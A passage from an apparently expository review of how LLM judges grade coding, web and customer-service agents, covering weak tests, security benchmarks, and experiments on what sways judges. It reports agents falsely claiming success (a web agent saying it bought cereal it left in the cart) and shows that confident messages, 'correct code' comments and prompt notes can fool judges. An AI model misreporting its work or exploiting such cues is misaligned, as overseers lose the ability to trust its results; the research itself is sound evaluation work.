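*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent follow-up to UTBoost, found a larger problem. It strengthened the tests for half of the Verified tasks by aiming new tests at code that the old ones never ran, and by creating plausible but wrong patches to find what the tests would miss. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Some of those rejections may be unfair, since added tests can also require unstated details, as the later check on Shen and colleagues' patches suggested. Even so, the result is strong evidence that weak tests remained a problem for agents released after 2024.

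These findings suggest that bad tests may make judges look better than they are, rather than worse. Judges in Li's study approved most passing patches, and Li counted all those approvals as correct. If a tenth or more of the passing patches are wrong, some of those approvals are false acceptances that the tests missed.

### Security patches that stop the crash

Weak tests are a particular problem in security work, where many benchmarks check only whether a known attack still crashes the program. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 real bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. Each bug came with an input that triggered it, the project's existing tests, and the tests the developers added with their fix.

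One example is PHP's `range()` function, which crashed on the call `range(9.9, [])`. One possible patch raises an error when either input is not text. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which mixes a number and text and which PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' fix stops the crash and keeps that call working. Only the test they added with the fix distinguishes the two patches.

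Le and colleagues ran three Claude models with the OpenCode scaffold.

| Model | Patches that stop the crash | Patches that pass the developers' tests | Crash-stopping patches that fail the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests, so a benchmark that checked only for the crash would have counted them as correct. The projects' existing tests did little to catch these failures, since 94.6% of Opus 4.7's patches passed those tests.

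The 32.7% figure does not apply to SWE-bench, which already uses the tests developers added with their fixes. Le and colleagues acknowledge that those tests can also be too narrow. Some of the patches that stopped a crash but failed the tests may therefore be sound fixes that differed from the developers' choices, as in the pylint case.

They also describe a correct patch that failed for a reason unrelated to its quality. An agent fixed a bug in Fiber, a web framework, and updated a test in a file that the maintainers had also changed. The grading program could not insert the maintainers' changes into the edited file, so it recorded a failure. Restoring the original test files before grading avoids this. Otherwise, an agent that often edits tests would get more undeserved failures than one that doesn't, and a judge that approved its patches would appear to make more errors on that agent.

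### Re-examining Li's patches

Faulty tests could in principle produce Li's main result even if the judges were perfect. Suppose an issue has an over-strict test, and a strong and a weak agent both fail it. The strong agent's patch is more likely to fix the issue, so a perfect judge would approve it more often, and Li's calculation would show higher false acceptance for the strong agent. Comparing agents on the same issue does not remove this problem, because both patches have the same "failed" label.

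To look for cases where the tests were wrong, Li had GPT-5.5 re-examine 489 patches. For each of the 35 agents, Li drew five patches that failed the tests but that at least two of the three judges had approved, and five that passed but that at least two had rejected. Li added up to two failures and two successes per agent on which all three judges agreed with the tests. GPT-5.5 saw the issue, the maintainers' fix, their test changes and the agent's patch, but not the test result or the judges' verdicts. The prompt told GPT-5.5 that if a patch would fail only because of details missing from the issue, it should call the patch correct and flag the tests as overspecified.

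| Test result | Judges' verdict | Patches | GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | At least two approved | 175 | 41 (23.4%) |
| Passed | At least two rejected | 175 | 86 (49.1%) |
| Failed | All rejected | 69 | 2 (2.9%) |
| Passed | All approved | 70 | 2 (2.9%) |

GPT-5.5 agreed with the tests on more than three-quarters of the failed patches that most judges had approved. If it is right, the judges were wrong to approve most of those patches.

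GPT-5.5 flagged the tests as overspecified in only 18 of its 41 disagreements on these patches. In the other 23, it considered the patch correct and did not flag the tests, yet the patch had failed. An unreliable test could explain a few of these. Others may have failed one of the project's older tests, meaning the patch broke something. Many are probably GPT-5.5's mistakes. If the tests were wrong only in the 18 flagged cases, they were wrong about roughly 10% of these patches.

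The objection applies more strongly to the false-rejection rates. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the passing patches that most judges had rejected, it labeled almost half of them incorrect. That fits the evidence of weak tests from Wang and colleagues and from SWE-ABS, and it suggests that some of the apparent false rejections were correct.

### Why the corrected rates barely move

Li used the disagreements to estimate how likely each patch's label was to be wrong, and then recalculated the error rates. The average false-acceptance rate fell from 58.9% to 56.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 60.6% to 56.6% for GPT-5 mini, and from 36.7% to 34.3% for GPT-6 Sol. (These are averages over the 35 agents, so they differ slightly from the medians given earlier.)

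These changes are small, even though GPT-5.5 disputed 23.4% of the approved failures, because an approved patch reclassified as correct is subtracted from both the approved failures and the total failures. Suppose 400 patches failed their tests and a judge approved 236 of them, or 59%. At the dispute rates in the table, about 55 of the approved patches and 5 of the rejected ones would turn out to be correct. That leaves 340 wrong patches, of which the judge approved 181, or 53%.

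But some of the 600 passing patches also turn out to be wrong. Suppose 65 are wrong and the judge approved 45 of them, which is plausible for a judge like Gemini that approves about 90% of all passing patches. The judge has then approved 226 of 405 wrong patches, or 56%. The first correction removes false acceptances from the count, and the second adds ones that the tests had missed.

The correlation between an agent's resolve rate and its false-acceptance rate also hardly changed. It went from 0.890 to 0.889 for Gemini, from 0.848 to 0.814 for GPT-5 mini, and from 0.899 to 0.888 for GPT-6 Sol. These correlations use the raw rates, so Li has not directly corrected the comparison within issues.

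GPT-5.5 did not dispute a larger share of the approved failures from strong agents than from weak ones, although it should have if faulty tests had caused the gradient. The correlation between an agent's dispute rate and its resolve rate was −0.003. Because the dispute rate hardly varies with agent strength, correcting for it leaves the gap between agents almost intact. For example, if a judge approves 40% of a weak agent's failed patches and 65% of a strong agent's, removing the disputed patches at the rates in the table lowers these figures to about 34% and 59%, which leaves the gap at 25 points.

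This is useful evidence against the objection, but the check is coarse. It includes only five approved failures per agent, so one changed opinion moves an agent's dispute rate by 20 percentage points, and a moderate trend could easily go unnoticed.

### Why another model cannot settle the question

GPT-5.5 had more information than the judges, but it also had to work out what each patch would do by reading it. It may therefore miss the same hard-to-see faults that the judges missed, and wrongly conclude that the patch is correct and the tests are at fault. It may also reject the same unusual but valid solutions that the judges rejected. Seeing the maintainers' fix could make this mistake more likely, since a model may treat any departure from that fix as a fault.

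In Li's table, GPT-5.5 rarely disputed test results that all the judges agreed with, but disputed many more when most judges disagreed with the tests. We would expect this pattern if the judges had correctly identified faulty tests, but also if GPT-5.5 and the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Two of the three judges are OpenAI models, like GPT-5.5, which makes shared mistakes more plausible.

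Shared mistakes could also hide a trend with agent strength. If strong agents write wrong patches that are especially convincing to models, GPT-5.5 might accept too many of them, making the corrected gradient too small. The corrected gradient would be too large if GPT-5.5 wrongly penalises strong agents' correct patches for how they differ from the maintainers' fix, because it would then miss some of the faulty tests. Li's data do not show how often GPT-5.5 makes either error, so the model's verdicts cannot put firm limits on the effect of bad tests.

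Running stronger tests on the disputed patches would give evidence that doesn't depend on a model's reading of them, although someone would still have to check that each new test follows from the issue. More tests would not help with cases like Wang and colleagues' 51 undecided patches, where the issue doesn't say what the program should do. Those cases need a decision from people who know what the software is for.

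## Experiments on why judges accept failed work

Faulty tests seem to account for only a minority of the failed patches that judges approve. Judges might approve the rest because they accept the agent's claims about its own work, respond to comments and variable names instead of what the code does, favour their own model family, or mistake patches that almost work for correct ones. Researchers have tested the first two explanations by changing one thing at a time, but most of the evidence on the other two is observational.

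### The agent's own report

Coding agents often end a task with a message describing what they did. Li hid these messages from the judges in the main comparison, so the messages cannot have caused the errors measured there. But judges that read whole trajectories see them, and Li predicted that the messages would make judges more lenient towards failed patches.

To test this, Li took 100 of the issues and 21 agents whose final messages were available. This gave 2,100 patches, of which around 820 had failed their tests. Each judge graded every patch three times: alone, with the agent's final message about it, and with a message from the same agent about a different issue. The unrelated message was a control for the effect of adding any text at all. Li randomised the order of the three requests and sent them close together, so that changes to a provider's model would affect all three about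 equally. The table gives the change in false acceptance in percentage points.

| Judge | Own message, compared with patch alone (95% interval) | Unrelated message, compared with patch alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.47 (−4.16 to +0.99) | −0.24 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.49 (−2.84 to +1.67) | −0.73 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.61 (−1.83 to +3.51) | −0.12 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and two of the three effects of the agent's own message are opposite to the prediction. The intervals make an average increase of more than about 1 to 3.5 points unlikely, depending on the judge. In the main study, by comparison, false acceptance differed by 21 to 26 points between the stronger and weaker halves of the agents. The messages didn't help the judges either, since approval of successful patches changed by less than half a point.

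The average effect could be near zero even if some agents' messages made a judge more likely to accept a patch and others made it less likely. For Gemini, the effect ranged from −20 to +11 points across agents, somewhat more variation than chance would predict (p = 0.032). The other two judges showed no such variation. With only about 40 failed patches per agent and several tests of this kind, the Gemini result may well be due to chance. The experiment also covers only a short message added to a patch, whereas a full trajectory gives an agent many more chances to present its work favourably.

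### Confident messages in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, reached a different conclusion about customer-service agents, which talk to a simulated customer and change records in a database. Advani used the final state of the database as the reference label and sorted the failures by the agent's closing message. In a "false success", the agent claimed to have done something, such as processing a refund, when the task had failed. In an "honest failure", it admitted that it couldn't do the job, handed the customer to a human, or was still asking for permission to proceed.

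Three judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B) rated conversations with a confident closing message as more complete than those with an admission of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Advani concludes that judges treat confident language as evidence of completion.

The gap alone doesn't establish that, because the conversations in the two groups differ in what the agents did before the closing message. An agent's admission of failure is also good evidence of failure, and a judge should use it.

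Advani also tried removing the closing message, but this did little to help the judges tell false successes from real ones. Across five judges, the AUC changed by between −0.02 and +0.08, and the best result without the message was only 0.64. This suggests the message was not the main thing misleading them. Even when Advani removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool records, the judges still rated honest failures as less complete than false successes, so something in the agents' actions must contribute to the difference.

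A small rewriting test gives better evidence that wording matters. Advani took conversations in which an agent had failed and admitted it, and had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages as confident claims of success, without changing the actions. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 conversations (24%). This shows that a false claim can mislead a judge when it replaces an admission of failure. Li tested whether adding a message to a patch changes the verdict. A judge that sees only the patch has no admission of failure for a message to replace, and if nearly all the messages describe the patch as a fix, they give the judge little information about which patches work. The two results do not conflict, because the experiments made different comparisons and Li's judges were newer.

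Advani found that judges also did poorly on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps for email, shopping and payments. The judges saw a list of the agent's calls to the apps but no closing message, and the best AUC was 0.54. But this test compared false claims of success with admitted failures, so the agent had failed every task in it. A judge that correctly rejected them all would also score about 0.5, so the low AUC is weak evidence that the judges were misled.

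### Comments, names and unused code

Text inside the code can also affect judges' verdicts. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took programs that people had submitted to a programming contest, 200 correct and 200 incorrect in each of five languages. They removed the existing comments, then changed the programs without altering their behaviour. One change added the comment "correct code" at the top. The table shows the share of Python programs that four of the judges accepted before and after.

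| Judge | Incorrect programs accepted | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% → 49.0% | 84.7% → 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% → 48.2% | 79.7% → 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% → 34.7% | 64.2% → 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% → 41.9% | 49.0% → 83.3% |

An unsupported two-word comment raised false acceptance by 12 to 25 points. It also raised acceptance of correct programs. For Claude and Llama, this second increase was larger than the first, so their Youden index rose slightly. The comment mostly made the judges more lenient, without making them consistently worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

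Comments can also lead judges to reject correct work. When Moon and colleagues added comments describing a different task from the one the program performed, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python programs fell from 84.7% to 60.5%. Comments suggesting that a beginner wrote the program had a smaller negative effect.

Variable names and program length affected verdicts even without any claim about quality. Replacing the variable names with random 24-letter strings raised Gemini's acceptance of incorrect Python programs from 36.5% to 48.2%, although such names make code harder for people to read. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight, which made the programs about five times as long, raised false acceptance to 53.4%.

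Moon and colleagues then asked Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict. The "correct code" comment now raised false acceptance by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but Gemini's average accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

These experiments identify a cause because they changed only the comment, the names or the unused code. They are less informative about current judges of coding agents, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and contest programs are much shorter and more self-contained than the projects in SWE-bench. It is unclear why a two-word comment affected these judges so much when Li's longer messages had no measurable effect. Newer judges may have learned to discount such claims, or a comment inside the code may influence judges more than a message beside it.

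### Notes in the judge's prompt

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, changed the prompt but not the code. The judge had to choose the better of two answers to a programming problem, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers added a note about each answer, always attaching the cue they were testing to the first. One pair of notes described the first answer as confident and constructive in tone and the second as hesitant and somewhat negative. They ran every pair of answers in both orders, so the cue was attached to the correct answer in one run and to the incorrect answer in the other.

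The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model trained on code, chose correctly on 2,409 pairs of attempted repairs to faulty contest programs.

| Note on the first answer | Accuracy when the first answer is correct | Accuracy when the second answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 67.4% | 49.3% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 93.0% | 12.7% |
| A refined revision | 87.7% | 20.0% |
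| Follows an expert handbook | 82.8% | 26.5% |
| From a well-known model | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 51.2% | 61.7% |

With the note about tone, the judge chose the first answer about 90% of the time, whether or not it was correct. If Zhao and colleagues had tested only pairs in which the first answer was correct, the note would have seemed to make a mediocre judge excellent. Calling an answer extended and detailed made the judge less likely to choose it.

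The notes also made the judge more consistent. When asked the same question twice, it gave the same answer 66% of the time without a note and 87% of the time with the note about tone. The increase occurred because the judge was following the note both times. Agreement between repeated verdicts is therefore a poor guide to accuracy.

This judge favoured whichever answer came first, even with no note. Such order effects matter when a judge compares patches side by side, but they cannot explain the errors in Li's study, where the judges saw one patch at a time.

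Zhao and colleagues report results for two other judges, but neither set is dependable. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, gave a usable verdict on only 44% of the items. The third judge is a GPT model whose version they do not clearly identify. For all 11 notes on all three tasks, the change in its overall score from the no-note score matches Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places. Two different models would not produce 33 identical changes, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. The experiment is good evidence that notes can dominate the verdicts of one small model, but it does not show how strongly they affect a large one.

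### Favouring the judge's own family

Many companies use a judge from the same family as the agent, so a preference for the family's own work would be a serious problem. The idea comes from research on judges of ordinary text. Li cites Zheng and colleagues (2023) and Panickssery and colleagues (2024) on judges favouring their own output, and Wataoka and colleagues (2024) on judges preferring text with low perplexity, meaning text a model can easily predict. The last finding suggests how a preference could arise without the judge recognising the author, since a model can probably predict its own style easily.

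The evidence from agents is mixed. Li looked at 14 same-family comparisons in AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-browsing tasks with expert labels. In three of them, the difference was large enough that the 95% interval excluded zero:

- A Claude 3.7 judge accepted the Claude agent's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks.
- A Qwen judge accepted the Qwen agent's successes 10.8 points more often than other agents' successes.
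- A Llama judge accepted the Llama agent's failures 7.9 points less often.

The Claude and Llama results probably have little to do with the judge and agent sharing a model family. All 15 evaluators in the study, including ones from other companies, accepted the Claude agent's failures more often than average and the Llama agent's less often. The Claude judge's 5.7 points is close to the average of 5.0 across all 15. That leaves one of 14 comparisons in favour of self-preference, which could be due to chance.

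Li found a similar pattern with two customer-service agents, one running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on GPT-4o. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted the Claude agent's failures 22.8 points more often than the GPT-4o agent's on the same tasks. This doesn't look like favouritism, because two judges from other companies also accepted the Claude agent's failures more often. The gap was 19.3 points for GPT-5 mini, which comes from the company that made GPT-4o, and 16.6 for Gemini. GPT-6 Sol favoured the GPT-4o agent overall, apparently largely because it enforced a policy rule that the Claude agent broke more often.

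Zhao and colleagues tested the label's effect on code judgments by telling the judge that its own model family had written the first answer. Averaged over the two orders, this changed how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose that answer by +0.3 points for code generation, +1.5 for repairs and −3.7 for tests. The label had no consistent effect, although other notes easily changed the same judge's choices. The experiment did not vary which model had written the code, so it could not test whether the judge prefers its own family's style without a label.

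Self-preference is a poor explanation for the link between agent capability and false acceptance, since the link is about equally strong for judges from competing companies.

### Near misses

A patch that almost works should be harder to reject than one that is obviously wrong. Li looked for signs of this by checking whether other agents had solved the task. Li reasoned that if current agents can solve a task, a failed attempt is more likely to be close to a solution, and so more convincing.

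The idea came from the web-browsing data. Averaged over the 14 evaluators that use a language model, the false acceptance rate was 12.4% on tasks that no other agent had solved and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. This trend fell by about half when Li adjusted for which agent had failed and which benchmark the task came from. It remained positive for all 15 evaluators, but was clearly different from zero for only four.

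Before reading the verdicts on SWE-bench, Li predicted the same trend for code but found the reverse. False acceptance was 38 to 48 points lower on issues that every other agent had solved than on issues that none had. Adjusting for agent and repository reduced the gap to 20 to 24 points, still clearly different from zero. Li found no trend in either direction among the customer-service agents.

The reversal makes sense if an easy issue is also easy to grade. When nearly every agent solves an issue, the description probably makes the right fix clear, and a judge can see that a failed patch doesn't contain it. When no agent solves an issue, the agents may all have missed a requirement that the judge also misses. Over-strict tests could add to the effect. Li's data cannot separate these possibilities.

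The result also does not show that near misses are easy to reject, because Li's measure, the share of other agents that solved an issue, describes the issue rather than the patch. Suppose two agents fail the same issue, one because it overlooked a single case and the other because its patch breaks the whole program. Both patches get the same value, although only the first is a near miss. The positive trend for web agents has the same weakness, so it is not evidence that those judges accepted failed work because it was nearly correct.

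A better test would compare failed patches on the same issue by how many tests each passes. Li's analysis used only each patch's overall result, pass or fail.

### What could still explain the link with capability

Judges may accept more of stronger agents' failed patches because the faults in them are subtler. In the simplest version of this explanation, weak agents submit more empty patches, which every judge rejects. When Li removed the empty patches, the average correlation between resolve rate and false acceptance fell only from +0.819 to +0.777. Most of the correlation must therefore come from differences among the remaining patches, but nobody has yet measured how subtle their faults are.

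The main alternative explanation is style. Stronger agents might write longer patches, add more comments or follow the project's conventions more closely. Moon and colleagues showed that such changes can raise false acceptance even when the program's behaviour stays the same.

The two explanations make different predictions about successful work. An attractive style should make judges approve both good and bad patches more often, while subtler faults should raise approval only of bad ones. In Li's coding data, approval of successful patches rose with capability, though less than approval of failed ones, which suggests that style may play some part. But judges already approved most successful patches, so a general increase in leniency would mainly raise approval of failed ones. Among the web agents, approval of successful work tended to fall as capability rose for 12 of the 15 evaluators.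 That fits subtler faults better than style, but there were only four agents.

To test whether style explains the gap in how often judges accept failed patches from strong and weak agents, researchers could rewrite the patches in a common style, run the tests to confirm that their behaviour had not changed, and ask the judges again. If the gap disappeared, style would be the cause, but if it remained, the judges would be missing something about what the code does.

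## Expert-labelled trajectories and other kinds of agent

Most of the error rates so far use test results as reference labels, so faulty tests can distort them. Studies of other kinds of agent can use labels that do not depend on unit tests. Web agents carry out tasks on websites, and an expert can review a recorded run and decide whether it succeeded. Customer-service agents change records in a database, and a program can compare the final records with the correct ones. Neither method would fail an agent for not using a function name that the task never specified. Experts and database checks also make mistakes, but if judges show the same pattern of errors against them, faulty tests are unlikely to be the only cause.

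### Web agents and expert labels

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) collected 1,302 runs by four web agents on 351 tasks from five benchmarks. The tasks included shopping, posting on a forum and updating records in office software. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Six experts, all web-agent researchers, divided up the labelling. For each run, they used the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning to judge whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself.

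Lù and colleagues then compared 12 judges' verdicts on success with the experts' verdicts. The most precise judge was GPT-4o, which saw the agent's actions and reasoning and a text outline of the final page. Its precision was 69.8%, so about 30% of the runs it approved had failed. Lù and colleagues conclude that judges are not yet a reliable way to assess what agents can do.

This judge was far better at telling successes from failures than the patch judge in the earlier worked example, although their precision was similar (69.8% and 67.5%). Its precision was only slightly higher because the experts counted only about 27% of the test runs as successes, which left many more failures for the judge to approve by mistake. The table gives error rates for this judge and for the benchmarks' own grading rules, calculated from the published precision and acceptance figures.

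| Grader | Precision | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 69.8% | about 13% | 17% |
| The benchmarks' rules | 83.8% | about 4% | 44% |

The patch judge in the example approved 65% of failures, five times the rate. One likely reason is that the record of a web run includes the results of the agent's actions, such as the page it ended on, while a patch contains only what the agent wrote. Another is that these web agents were weak, so many of their failures were probably obvious.

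The judge still missed some plain failures. In one task, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart but stopped without buying it, and the judge approved the run because the agent had "purchased" it. In another, the agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row and wrote that this was the right item, and the judge accepted the claim. Li found that adding an agent's final message to a patch made no measurable difference, but a judge that reads a whole run sees much more of the agent's account. These two cases do not show how often that account misleads a judge.

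### How far the experts agreed

A second expert labelled the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, and the two experts agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of cases. Li found the same rate on the 84 test-set runs that had two labels and calculated a kappa of 0.78.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. If *a* is the share of cases on which they agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

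kappa = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The experts considered about 42% of the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs successful. Two people who each said "success" at random 42% of the time would both say "success" in about 18% of cases and both say "failure" in about 34%, so they would agree on roughly 51% of cases by chance. With an observed agreement of 0.893, kappa is (0.893 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.78.

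The same percentage of agreement can mean much less when successes are rare. If only 10% of runs had succeeded, two people who guessed "success" at random 10% of the time would agree on 82% of runs, and 89.3% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.41.

A kappa of 0.78 is good, but the experts disagreed on nine of the 84 runs. The second round of labelling covered mainly one agent, so it can't show whether experts find some agents harder to assess than others. The experts also read the agents' reasoning, so a false claim in it could have misled them as it misled the judge.

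### Rules that reject valid work

The benchmarks' rules rarely passed a failed run, but they rejected 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. For example, one WebArena task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but it was marked as failing because the rule accepted only the park's name, much as an over-strict unit test rejects a correct patch.

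The rules also underestimated some agents' success rates more than others', so a grader that doesn't use a language model can also have differential error. The experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 31.3% of its runs and the Qwen agent in 22.3%. The rules gave rates of 16.3% and 19.5%, which wrongly put the Qwen agent ahead.

Newer benchmarks still have this problem. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two researchers checked the runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks graded by scripts. They found no failures among the runs that the scripts had passed. Among the runs that the scripts had failed, one researcher found 37 successes and the other found 35, with 34 in common. The causes included ambiguous instructions and tasks with several valid solutions. In *SCALECUA* (2026), experts checked 160 runs on automatically generated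 tasks and agreed with the grading programs on 82.5% of them. Checks on the final state of a computer or database are therefore imperfect references too. They usually err by failing successful runs, which makes judges that correctly accept those runs look too lenient.

### The strongest agent's failures

Li reanalysed the 1,106 runs in AgentRewardBench's test set, using the published verdicts of 15 evaluators, 14 based on language models and one consisting of the benchmarks' own rules. As in the coding study, Li compared each agent's failures with other agents' failures on the same tasks. All 15 evaluators were more lenient towards failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four agents, by an average of 5.0 percentage points. They were stricter with failures by Llama 3.3, the weakest, by an average of 6.7 points.

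This is the same direction as in the coding study, and because it comes from expert labels, it is harder to blame the coding result on bad tests. The rules also accepted more of Claude's failures, even though they cannot respond to an agent's confident writing. Perhaps some of those runs came closer to success than the experts' yes-or-no labels show, though for at least one evaluator the difference was only 0.3 points.

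Four agents are too few to establish a trend. They can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal between strength and false acceptance would occur by chance 2 times in 24. Even the clearest possible result would therefore have a two-sided p-value of about 0.08, and Li's was 0.17. The agreement of 15 evaluators doesn't solve this, because they all graded the same runs, and anything that made failures in Claude's runs hard to spot could affect every evaluator. The agents also differ in more than strength. For example, Llama cannot read images, so it did not attempt one of the five benchmarks.

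Li also tested whether each evaluator's errors depended on the agent, using the same kind of shuffle as in the coding study. After correction for the number of tests, 5 of the 14 language-model evaluators showed a significant effect, but Li had required at least half for this dataset to count as support. All three judges in the coding study showed such an effect. However, that study had 35 patches per issue, and the web data had at most four runs per task, so the test could easily miss a real effect. The web data are consistent with the coding result but add only modest support.

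### Newer judges of computer use

Judges of web and desktop agents have since improved. For *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) had at least two people label every run by six web agents. They then built WebJudge, which lists the key requirements of a task and selects the screenshots most relevant to them. WebJudge agreed with the human labels about 85% of the time.

High overall agreement can hide a substantial false-acceptance rate. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that WebJudge accepted at least 22% of failures in their tests, and the older WebVoyager judge at least 45%. Their own judge, based on GPT-5.2, writes its criteria before it sees the run, then looks for the screenshots relevant to each one. It accepted 1% to 8% of failures and agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each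 other. Rosset and colleagues refined it over 32 experiments by checking each version against human labels, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks and agents.

The judge in *CUA-Universe* (2026) grades agents that use both a graphical interface and a command line. Three people who did not know its scores checked 480 runs it had accepted and found 475 complete successes, five partial successes and no failures. Of 480 runs it had rejected, 25 were complete successes. When the results are weighted to match how often the judge accepts runs, it agrees with the human labels 97.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.94.

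These results show that a language model can grade an agent's work accurately when the record contains evidence of the outcome, such as a screenshot of an order confirmation. We can infer little from them about judges that only read patches.

### How GPT-6 Sol chose the worse agent

Judges can also go wrong because their definition of success differs from the one used for the reference label. Li found a case of this in τ-bench, a benchmark where agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Agents based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each attempted 155 tasks four times. The reference label depends on the final state of the database. Four judges read the company's policy and the full conversation, including the agent's tool calls and their results.

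On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 62.0% of the time and Claude 71.1%, a difference of 9.0 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. Three of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, also rated GPT-4o lower, by between 11.3 and 21.1 points. GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1), so a team relying on that judge would have confidently chosen the agent that completed fewer tasks.

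GPT-6 Sol was a very strict judge. Averaged over the two agents, it accepted only 7% of failed conversations but rejected 79% of successful ones. It was stricter with Claude than with GPT-4o. Across the retail and airline tasks, it rejected 350 of Claude's roughly 391 successful conversations (about 90%) and 236 of GPT-4o's roughly 348 (about 68%).

Much of the difference seems to come from the rule in the τ-bench policies that an agent should not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, averaging 7.4 times per successful retail conversation. GPT-4o broke it in 43% of its successful retail conversations, averaging 0.5 times per conversation. The database check does not test for this rule.

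Li searched GPT-6 Sol's explanations for mentions of the rule. It came up in about 111 (31.7%) of the 350 rejections of Claude's successes and in none of the 236 rejections of GPT-4o's. If GPT-6 Sol had approved those 111 conversations, its approval rate for Claude's successes would have been about 39%, higher than its rate for GPT-4o's. This estimate is rough because some of the 111 may have had other faults, and a judge's explanation may not give the real basis for its verdict.

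GPT-6 Sol was clearly wrong by the database's standard. But under Li's prompt, a conversation counted as successful only if the agent made the right changes and followed the policy. Claude broke the policy every time, so a judge that applied the prompt literally would have rejected all of its conversations.

GPT-6 Sol did not apply that standard consistently either. It approved about 41 of Claude's successful conversations, all of which broke the rule, and it never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successes. It seems to have penalized frequent violations but not occasional ones.

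The team needs to decide whether the rule matters before more labels could settle which agent is better. The rule may matter a lot if the company's software can't handle a message and a tool call together. If it is only a convention, a customer whose order is correct has no reason to care. Once it has decided, the team can label conversations by that standard and measure the judge's errors against those labels. It should do this for both agents, because error rates measured on GPT-4o would not reflect Claude's behavior.

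Li's prompt for judging patches has the same ambiguity, since it mentions both the maintainers' expectations and the tests. If one agent writes working patches in an unusual style, a strict judge may give it lower scores for that style, even though the tests don't check it.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) found in *GAUGE* that people can also apply the wrong standard. They examined a common way of choosing between customer-service agents, in which a language model plays the customer, a judge scores the conversations, and the team releases the agent with the higher score. Teams often check such judges against human satisfaction ratings. Bodhwani and colleagues asked whether those ratings are related to whether the agent did its job.

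The study's main dataset has about 3,700 conversations by 25 agents built on models from six companies, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The tasks come from the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The reference label comes mainly from checking the final database, although in retail a language model also scores some requirements. That scoring changed the result in 4.5% of the cases where it applied.

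Four judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, acted as supervisors and scored every conversation. They saw the task and the tool calls, and their instructions prioritized following the policy and solving the customer's problem. Language models also acted as ordinary shoppers, seeing only the messages and rating how the service felt.

Separately, three people rated 150 conversations by versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, some of which Bodhwani and colleagues had deliberately handicapped. Like the simulated shopper, the raters saw only the messages. They were told to rate the experience of being served, even if the agent had not solved the problem. The table shows how many conversations that scored at least 5 out of 7 had failed.

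| Rater | Failure rate, all conversations | Failure rate, conversations scored 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, rating satisfaction | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| Model as shopper, rating satisfaction | 40.2% | 32.7% |
| Model as supervisor, rating policy and resolution | 40.2% | 20.0% |

In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, the human panel's satisfaction did not indicate whether the task had succeeded. The 57.5% is 23 of only 40 conversations, so its margin of error is about 15 points either way. But across all 150 conversations, satisfaction and success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.15), which makes a strong positive link very unlikely.

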